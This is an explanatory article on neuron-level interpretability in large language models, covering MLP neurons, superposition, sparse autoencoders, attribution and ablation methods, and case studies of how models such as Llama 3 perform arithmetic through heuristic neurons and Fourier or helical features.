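# Neuron-level interpretability of reasoning, reliability and safety in large language models

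## Neurons in a language model and how they are studied

Neuron-level interpretability is the study of what individual neurons do inside an artificial neural network. A neuron here is a number that a computer program calculates, and it has little in common with a brain cell beyond the name. Researchers apply this approach to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find which neurons matter when a model adds two numbers, answers a factual question, invents a fact or refuses a dangerous request. It is part of a wider field called mechanistic interpretability. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare that field's goal to recovering readable source code from a compiled program in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*.

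A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write an answer, the program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

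Developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token on very large amounts of text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on formatted examples of instructions and responses. In preference training, people judge the model's outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Keller and Eisenmann also describe reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long run of intermediate tokens before the answer. The later stages ordinarily adjust the network's weights without adding or removing neurons, so a base model and the chat model made from it have the same neurons in the same places, and researchers can compare the two neuron by neuron.

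### One token through a layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Take the last token of "The capital of France is". The model first looks up a vector for it, the embedding. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. If $r$ is the stream at one token position on entering a layer, the layer does two things:

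$$r_{\text{mid}} = r + \text{Attention}(r_{\text{all positions so far}}), \qquad r_{\text{next}} = r_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(r_{\text{mid}})$$

The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each block. Attention moves information between positions. It calculates a weight for each earlier token and adds a weighted mixture of vectors from those positions, so information about "France" can reach the position of "is". The MLP block, also called the feed-forward network, then processes each position separately with the same weights. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get the logits.

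*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays until a later layer removes it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split the final vector into the contribution of each block, and can split an MLP block's contribution into those of its neurons in the same way.

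### The MLP as a weighted sum

The MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix (the down-projection) to get back to the width of the stream. The list in the middle typically has four times as many entries as the stream has dimensions. Those entries are the neurons. Written out neuron by neuron, the block is

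$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

where $k_i$ holds neuron $i$'s input weights, $a_i$ is its activation and $v_i$ is its value vector. The input weights and the value vector are fixed once training ends. Only the activation changes from one input to the next.

For example, suppose a toy block has three neurons and a two-dimensional stream. Let $\sigma$ be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and let the input be $x$ = (2, −1).

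| Neuron | Input weights | Weights · input | Activation | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (−2, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The contributions sum to (0, 4), so the stream goes from (2, −1) to (2, 3). Suppose this is the last layer and the vocabulary has only two tokens: A, whose logit is the first coordinate, and B, whose logit is the second. A led by 3 before the block, and B leads by 1 after it. Neuron 2 moved the difference by 6 towards B, neuron 1 moved it by 2 towards A, and neuron 3 had no effect on this input's logits despite its large value vector.

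Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, and many other recent models use a gated version. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, give its formula, which in the notation used here becomes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \big[\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\big]\, v_i, \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the whole product in square brackets. The output is still a sum of value vectors weighted by the activations, but these can now be strongly negative. For example, if neuron 2 has gate weights $g$ = (1, 1) and a second set $u$ = (0, 2), then on the same input the gate yields SiLU(1) ≈ 0.73, the other factor is −2, and the activation is about −1.46. Neuron 2 now contributes roughly (2.9, −5.8), which pushes the output towards A. The same value vector can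 therefore promote a token on one input and suppress it on another, so looking only at a gated neuron's highest activations can miss the effect of its most negative ones.

### Why these coordinates and not others

Some earlier work treated the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection, as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these coordinates with the MLP's activations by looking for circuits, small sets of components that together account for a behaviour. On a grammar task where Llama 3.1 8B must pick the verb form that agrees with the subject, circuits made of activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

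Their proposed explanation is that activations form a privileged basis and outputs do not. A basis is the set of axes used to measure a vector. The residual stream's axes are arbitrary because rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. This fails inside the MLP because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the axes therefore changes what the network computes, which makes training more likely to align useful features with individual neurons. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), calling the dimensions neurons has no meaning without a privileged basis.

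In practice, the contrast is less sharp. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates took on extreme values, which would not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the stream had no such outliers and the models performed just as well, so the special coordinates look like an unnecessary side effect of training.

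### Neurons with several meanings

A privileged basis allows one neuron to correspond to one feature of the input, but doesn't guarantee it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks. They trained a model to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually all present, the model kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with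 each other. In a regular pentagon, a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and at about −0.81 on the two directions further away. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and the positive ones do limited harm as long as two features rarely occur together. A model with more dimensions can store many more features with little interference, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far these results carry over to large models.

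Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, if a network has no more features than neurons but stores them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. With superposition, a feature can still be confined to a single neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a hypothetical model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, with no feature shared between neurons. A researcher who tested this model only on code would see 100 neurons that appeared to be dedicated to Python, and would miss that switching one off also removes a romance-novel feature.

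A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a separate small network that researchers train on a model's activations $x$, with two steps:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. The dictionary $f$ is much longer than $x$ so that each entry may specialise in one thing. According to Zhang and colleagues, its length is often 16 to 128 times the model's width.

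*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's reconstruction loses information. When researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on pre-training text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one. Studying neurons directly requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error, and Arora and colleagues found that they could explain a model's behavior on a grammar task with about as few neurons as SAE features.

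### The basic operations

Most studies of neurons combine a few simple operations. The cheapest is to contrast activations between two conditions, for example refused and answered requests:

$$d_i = \text{mean}(a_i \mid \text{condition 1}) - \text{mean}(a_i \mid \text{condition 2})$$

Zhang and colleagues describe a study of writing style that identified relevant neurons by comparing their average activations on positive and negative texts. They recommend the method only as a first pass. A neuron can be highly active but have no effect on the output because a later layer cancels its contribution, and relevant neurons will stay inactive if the dataset never elicits the behaviour.

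Probing trains a simple classifier on the activations to predict a property. For a yes-or-no property, the classifier is usually $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot a + b)})$, where $a is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset set by training, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property holds. A neuron with a large weight is taken to be informative. But a probe measures correlation, and with thousands of neurons to choose from, some will match almost any label by chance or because of a quirk in the data. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want probes tested on data unlike the training set.

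Attribution estimates how much each neuron contributed to a particular output. One picks a number $m$ to explain, often the difference between two logits, and multiplies the activation by the slope of $m$ with respect to it:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

In the toy block with ReLU, let $m$ be B's lead over A. The slope of $m$ with respect to neuron 2's activation is 6 and the activation is 1, so the neuron's attribution is 6. This equals its actual contribution because nothing nonlinear comes after the neuron. In a deep model, the slope holds only near the current activation, so the attribution can be wrong. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over a series of steps between a baseline activation and the actual one. RelP, a newer method, freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at their current values so that the rest behaves linearly.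 It needs only one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

Attribution is faster than testing neurons directly because it scores every neuron at once, whereas direct testing takes a separate run for each. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows a now-common procedure, using RelP on 400 examples to produce a broad list of candidate neurons and then running causal tests.

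Those tests are interventions, in which the researcher overwrites an activation and lets the rest of the model run. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation to its average over a dataset. Activation patching inserts the value from another input or another model, and scaling multiplies the value by a constant. For neuron 2 in the toy block, assuming an average activation of 0.5, they give:

| Operation | Neuron 2's activation | B's lead over A |
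|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | −2 |
| Patching from the input (2, 1) | 3 | 13 |
| Scaling by 2 | 2 | 7 |

Both ablations flip the prediction to A, though by different amounts, and the choice between them can change a study's result. A neuron's activation may almost never be zero, so setting it to zero can put the later layers in an unusual state. With patching, the result depends on the pair of inputs. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris to Rome, the patched component carries information about the country. The experiment can't show which components carry information that the two prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

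The last operation, multiplying a value vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U v_i$, needs no input. It gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, showing which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses when its activation is positive. Researchers call this the logit lens, a name first used for applying the same operation to the residual stream partway through the model. In the toy block, the value vector (−2, 4) suppresses A and promotes B. The method captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in an early layer may affect the output only through later layers, in which case its list of tokens can look like noise.

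### Two measures

Once a study has selected a circuit $C$, it needs to know how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for. Faithfulness answers this by ablating everything outside the circuit:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average of the chosen measure when only the circuit is intact, $m(M)$ is its value in the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with every candidate component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's average behaviour. Arora and colleagues pair this score with completeness, which applies the same formula with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. A good circuit has a completeness score near 0.

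Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the toy block, with zero ablation, $m$ is 1 for the full model, −3 for the empty one and 3 for neuron 2 alone, so neuron 2 has a faithfulness of 6/4 = 1.5. It scores higher than the full model because the ablation removes neuron 1, which lowers $m$. Real models also contain such opposing components, and a search for neurons that help with a task will tend to miss them.

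When two methods select two sets of neurons, $S$ and $T$, Jaccard overlap measures how far they agree:

$$J(S,T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

The overlap score can be lower than the fraction of neurons two sets share. Two sets of 100 neurons with 50 in common score 50/150, or about 0.33. Two random sets of 100 out of 10,000 neurons would share about one neuron and score around 0.005, so a low score can still be far above chance.

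### Four kinds of claim

Studies of neurons tend to report their results in similar words, even when their evidence supports quite different claims. A *detection claim* is that a set of neurons predicts a behaviour. A *control claim* is that changing the neurons changes the behaviour. A *localisation claim* is that these particular neurons carry the behaviour and that many others would not do so equally well. A *meaning claim* is that a description in words of what a neuron responds to or does is correct.

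Suppose a neuron N in a chat model is strongly active on 95% of the requests that the model refuses and on 5% of those it answers, so the detection claim holds. If the model still refuses all the same requests after a researcher sets N to zero, the control claim fails. This could happen if N responds to the word "weapon", which is frequent in the test set's harmful requests, and later layers don't use N's output. Conversely, if N had the same activation on every request, it would not predict refusals, but removing it might stop them because a later step depends on its constant contribution.

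Suppose that multiplying N's activation by twenty makes the model refuse even harmless requests. This demonstrates control. But if the researcher does the same to neurons drawn at random from the same layer and many of them also produce refusals, the localisation claim fails, because changing N is just one of many ways to disturb the model. An experiment on N alone would look like a success, so testing the claim requires a comparison with other neurons.

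Finally, suppose N passes that comparison: removing it stops most refusals, and removing other neurons does not. The researcher collects the twenty texts on which N is most active, sees that they all mention explosives, and labels it "explosives". But on a wider range of text, N responds just as strongly to caramel recipes. The label is wrong, although the claims about control and localisation still hold. Similar mistakes have happened with real models. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction in the model's activations depending on which dataset the example texts came from. The texts that most activate a direction often suggest a plausible meaning even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily.

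## Arithmetic in Llama 3: neurons that apply rules of thumb

A computer program can add two numbers by following a general procedure, such as working through the digits and carrying, or by looking up stored answers. Both methods give 5 for "2 + 3 =", so a language model's output doesn't show which one it uses. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched for the mechanism in individual neurons. They concluded that the models they studied combine many rules of thumb, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than using either method. In their account, each heuristic raises the scores of a group of numbers, and the model outputs the correct answer because it has the highest total score.

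They studied four base models: the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which have 6 to 7 billion. Most of their detailed results come from Llama 3 8B.

### From prompt to circuit

Each prompt has four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". Llama 3's tokenizer has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so the model produces the answer, 158, in one step. The numbers in the prompts ranged from 0 to 300. Nikankin and colleagues left out problems with negative or overlong answers, counted only the whole part of a quotient (45 ÷ 4 is 11), and kept only prompts the model answered correctly. For each of the four operators, they used 100 prompts to find the relevant components and another 100 to test them.

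They found the components by activation patching. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP block with its value from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If $r$ is the correct answer (158) and $r'$ is the answer to the other prompt (38), the effect of the replacement is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

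where $P$ is a token's probability before the replacement and $P^*$ its probability afterwards. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.001 to 0.002, both fractions equal 2 and $E$ is 1. If nothing changes, $E$ is 0. Because the formula uses ratios, a tiny probability that becomes slightly less tiny can produce a large score. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results, because the same components came out on top when they used logits instead.

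In this circuit, the first MLP block enriches the tokens for the two numbers and the operator. A few attention heads then copy information from these tokens to the equals sign. One head in layer 16 attends to the first number, one in layer 15 to the second, and one in layer 2 to the operator. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs 20. From about the middle of the network, the MLP blocks at the equals sign produce the answer. A probe trained to pick the answer out of 1,000 candidates succeeded only at this position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

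The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on average, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. Faithfulness is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit, which is 1 when the correct answer ranks first. An average of 0.96 therefore does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of the problems right. For example, if the correct answer is 158 and has a logit of 19.6, while 168 has a logit of 20, the ratio is 0.98 but the model's answer is wrong.

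Nikankin and colleagues then repeated the patching for single neurons in the later MLP blocks and found that only a few had a large effect. Faithfulness remained high when they kept the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their average activations. This left 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. The lists for two operators had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.54, which means they shared roughly 2,240 neurons. Because so many neurons mattered for one operator but not another, the researchers analyzed each operator separately from then on.

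### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

To see what an important neuron does, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many of these plots show clear stripes, bands or grids. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for instance, is strongly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also the logits of other numbers in that range, so it can't determine the answer by itself.

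Other neurons have to narrow down the choice. Here is a toy version with four rules, each of which adds one point to every number that satisfies it:

| Number | From 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 152 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

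No single rule identifies 158, but it has the highest total. Without the first rule, 158 ties with 128, but without the second it still has the highest total, because every number that ends in 8 is even. In the real model, hundreds of neurons contribute by different amounts.

The activation of *direct heuristic* neurons depends on both numbers in the prompt, and their value vectors raise the logits of suitable answers. *Indirect heuristic* neurons depend on only one of the numbers, for example on whether the first is even. Their value vectors often promote no sensible answers under the logit lens, and Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons supply features that later layers use. The first MLP block contains even simpler neurons, such as one that responds to numbers above 100 and another that responds to numbers ending in 8.

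### Sorting neurons into types

After looking through many of these plots, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of heuristic.

| Type | The neuron is active when | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | Addition: results from 240 to 270; the top tokens are 254, 255 and 253 |
| Modulo | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Multiplication: multiples of 13; the top tokens are 585, 936 and 546 |
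| Digit pattern | certain digits match | "1.2" covers 102, 112, 122 and so on |
| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | Subtraction: promotes 0 |
| Multiple results | the result is one of two to four unrelated values | Division: 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

An algorithm then tested every important neuron against every heuristic. For example, the rule "the result of the subtraction is between 150 and 180" covers 4,216 problems when both operands are between 0 and 300. The algorithm finds the 4,216 problems on which the neuron scores highest and calculates what fraction of them the rule covers. If the fraction is at least 0.6, here 2,530 problems, the algorithm labels the neuron with that heuristic. A neuron can have several labels. For an indirect heuristic, the neuron's score on a problem is its activation. For a direct heuristic, the score is the activation multiplied by the logit that the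 value vector gives to the correct answer, so a neuron that is active on the right problems but promotes the wrong numbers doesn't qualify.

The algorithm found at least one label for 91% of the 3,200 neurons per operator, but the threshold of 0.6 is easier to reach for some rules than for others. The rule about results from 150 to 180 covers about 9% of subtraction problems, so an unrelated neuron would score around 0.09. "The first number is even" covers half of them, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5, and a weak preference for even numbers is enough to reach 0.6. Because the algorithm tried hundreds of rules, some neurons probably got labels that describe them poorly. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by manually estimating how many labels were wrong or missing at different settings. They also acknowledge that the types reflect patterns that people find easy to recognise.

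In other respects, the labels are better supported than most descriptions of neurons, because they rest on a neuron's activation over the whole grid of problems, not just the few inputs that activate it most. But the grid contains only four-token arithmetic prompts, so it can't show whether a neuron also responds to something unrelated.

### Removing the rules

If the labels are right, removing the neurons with a given label should mainly lower accuracy on the problems that the rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic at a time to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on the covered problems. The average drop was 29 percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 95%. Accuracy doesn't fall further because some neurons stay inactive on problems that their rule covers,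 and because every problem also has support from other rules, as in the toy example.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the two numbers and the correct result of each problem to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those matching heuristics that shouldn't apply. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they removed the neurons for heuristics that should apply. This is good evidence for a localisation claim because the control neurons were also important for arithmetic. The two groups differed only in whether their labels fitted the problem, so the result supports the labels too.

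The analysis of wrong answers is less convincing. It compares 50 problems that the model got wrong with 50 that it got right. In total, the applicable neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit on the problems it got wrong, even though more neurons applied on average. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that failures come mainly from heuristics that promote the correct answer too weakly. That fits the data, but a slight difference in the average between two groups of 50 isn't enough to predict which problems the model gets wrong.

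Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the heuristics replace an earlier mechanism during training. They examined copies of Pythia that its developers had published from different points in training, from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually, and neurons from this set already accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution in the intermediate copies, on average. At every stage, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign of a different method that the heuristics later displaced, though one could have existed before step 23,000. Even the final model solved only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions, so these results describe only the minority of problems that Pythia can solve.

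### Symbols, code and word problems

The same calculation can be written in symbols ("17 + 25 ="), as Python code or as a word problem about apples, and models often succeed with one form and fail with another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) report that Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiplication was 75% for symbols, 97% for code and 65% for word problems. They asked whether this model and two smaller Llama 3.2 models use the same neurons for all three forms.

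The study selected neurons separately for each operator and format, using only problems that the model had solved. Attribution produced 2,000 candidates in each layer, then patching ranked them, and the study kept the best 200.

Jaccard overlap among the three lists peaked at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as the lists grew. Overlap between random lists would rise steadily with length, so the decline suggests that the formats share a core of highly ranked neurons, while lower-ranked neurons matter for only one format.

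To test this core, Naganna and colleagues kept only the shared neurons in the later MLP blocks and set the others to their averages. Faithfulness for addition and subtraction approached the full model's level at 100 to 500 neurons per layer, while multiplication and division recovered more gradually. When they instead removed only the shared neurons, faithfulness dropped quickly, while removing equally many random neurons had little effect. They describe the shared neurons as necessary and sufficient, which is true only within the later MLP blocks. The experiment left all the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so it doesn't show that the model turns a story into a calculation the same way it handles symbols.

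The heuristic labels agree across formats less than the neurons do. Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons by heuristic type in each format and found that, on average, 31% had exactly the same set of types in all three, with 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication. These figures are all far above chance, which is about 5% for addition. Partial agreement was also fairly high, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.75 between a neuron's types in two formats. Most shared neurons therefore behave similarly across formats, but the claim that they implement *the same* heuristics is too strong.

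### What a transplanted activation can show

Naganna and colleagues looked for calculations that the model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one and left everything else unchanged. Copying the activations of neurons in the top 50 for all three formats corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected around 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the rate varied more when they came from code. Doing the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing.

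They conclude that failures in one format come from different activation states in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment supports only part of this. It shows that a small set of neurons carries enough information to determine the answer, and that the rest of the network uses this information the same way whether it came from code, a story or symbols. The random control shows that most other neurons would not be enough to determine the answer.

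But the experiment doesn't show what went wrong in the failed run. The transplant covers layers 16 to 32, and by layer 19 a probe can read the correct answer from the residual stream in more than half of the successful runs. Many of the transplanted neurons respond to the result itself. About four fifths of the labels given to the addition neurons on symbolic prompts describe the result rather than the numbers being added, so copying these activations largely copies the answer. Suppose the model fails on "17 × 23 =" because an attention head moves the wrong information about 23 to the last token. The shared neurons would then work correctly, but on the wrong input, and transplanting their activations from a correct run would still repair the output. The transplant would also repair the output if the failed run had relied on a separate circuit, as long as the transplanted signal was strong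 enough to outweigh that circuit.

A second control, the *mismatched* condition, could help here by using activations from a successful run on a different calculation. If the output changes to that calculation's answer, the neurons are carrying an answer. If the model instead solves its own problem correctly, the transplant must have restored some general ability to calculate. Naganna and colleagues describe this control in their methods but discuss only the random control in their results. Another useful test would be to transplant only neurons that respond to a single number in the prompt, leaving the model to do the calculation itself.

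### Are arithmetic and language separate?

The neurons in these experiments matter for arithmetic, but they might matter just as much for grammar. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. Their circuits consist of edges, which are connections from one attention head or MLP block to another. For each task, they used an attribution method to select the top 2.5% of edges. They then tested how much of every other task's performance each circuit could support. These are some of the faithfulness scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

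| Circuit found on | Calculating | Spelling out the expression | Subject–verb agreement | Naming the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Spelling out the expression | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Naming the category | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

In the spelling-out task, the model turns "2 * 1 + 3" into "two times one plus three" without calculating anything. In the category task, it completes phrases such as "roses, and other" with "flowers".

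Whether a calculation was written in numerals or number words made little difference. On the same kind of problem in number words, the circuit for calculating with numerals scored 0.48, close to the 0.51 of the circuit found on number words. This agrees with the overlap that Naganna and colleagues found between formats. The task made a larger difference. The circuits for calculating and spelling out had little structural overlap, although both tasks start from the same expressions.

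Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language rely on largely separate circuits, but in Llama the separation is weaker in one direction. The calculation circuit is almost useless for naming categories, while the category-naming circuit scores 0.34 on calculation, more than half the calculation circuit's own 0.58. Qwen3 8B shows a similar imbalance, but in Gemma 2 2B the language circuits are of little use for arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues point out that a few heavily used edges could support several tasks even when the circuits share few edges overall.

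Another of their tasks, which is relevant to the bag of heuristics, asked models which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. The circuit for this task scored only 0.29 on actual calculation in Llama. They hypothesize that models may rely on something like heuristics instead of working through an expression in steps as people do. Their method treats each MLP block as a unit, so it can't show whether arithmetic and language use different neurons within the same block.

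### Waves and helices

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe the same kind of arithmetic as a more orderly process in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They mainly examined GPT-2 XL, an older model, after training it further on addition until it got 99.7% of test problems right. They broke down the logits that each block adds to the possible answers into waves. A wave with a period of 2 raises every second number, so it can favour even answers. A wave with a period of several hundred rises and falls slowly, so it favours large or small answers without distinguishing 108 from 109. The model's output was close to a sum of a few such waves, with short periods of around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

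They then filtered out one kind of wave at a time. Removing the slow waves from the MLP blocks cut accuracy to 36%, and the errors were typically 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. Removing the fast waves from attention cut accuracy to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Removing slow waves from attention or fast waves from the MLP blocks barely reduced accuracy. In this model, then, the MLP blocks mostly estimate the size of the answer, and attention mostly determines its exact value.

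This is one version of the idea that models calculate a rough answer and an exact one in parallel. Naganna and colleagues mention another version, in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) propose separate pathways for coarse and fine-grained processing. Llama 3 doesn't seem to split these calculations between attention and MLP blocks as GPT-2 XL does, since its MLP neurons include both range and modulo heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one part of a larger mechanism, and note that the main evidence for them comes from a model given extra training on addition. But Zhou and colleagues found similar features in GPT-J and Phi-2 without such training.

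Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, go further and propose an actual algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. In their account, a model represents a number $a$ by its size and by its position on several circles:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

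With a single circle, this shape is a helix, because the position moves round the circle as the number gets larger. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, as on a clock face. On the circle with $T = 10$, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 8 at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Adding angles on the circle with $T = 100$ gives the rough size of the sum.

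Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by fitting a helix to the residual stream at the first number's token and patching the fitted values into a run on a different problem. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original activations and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

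Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. The inputs to these neurons, measured before the nonlinearity, rise and fall in regular waves as $a$, $b$ or $a + b$ increases. When they replaced the inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

These neurons could well be the same as the heuristic neurons, described differently. If a neuron's input follows a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 8, 18 and 28, the neuron will be most active when the sum ends in 8, and the matching algorithm will classify it as a digit pattern. A wave with a long period will produce something like a range pattern. A neuron that is active when the result lies between 150 and 180 needs input that already depends on the result. The helix addresses where that input comes from, which the bag of heuristics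 doesn't explain.

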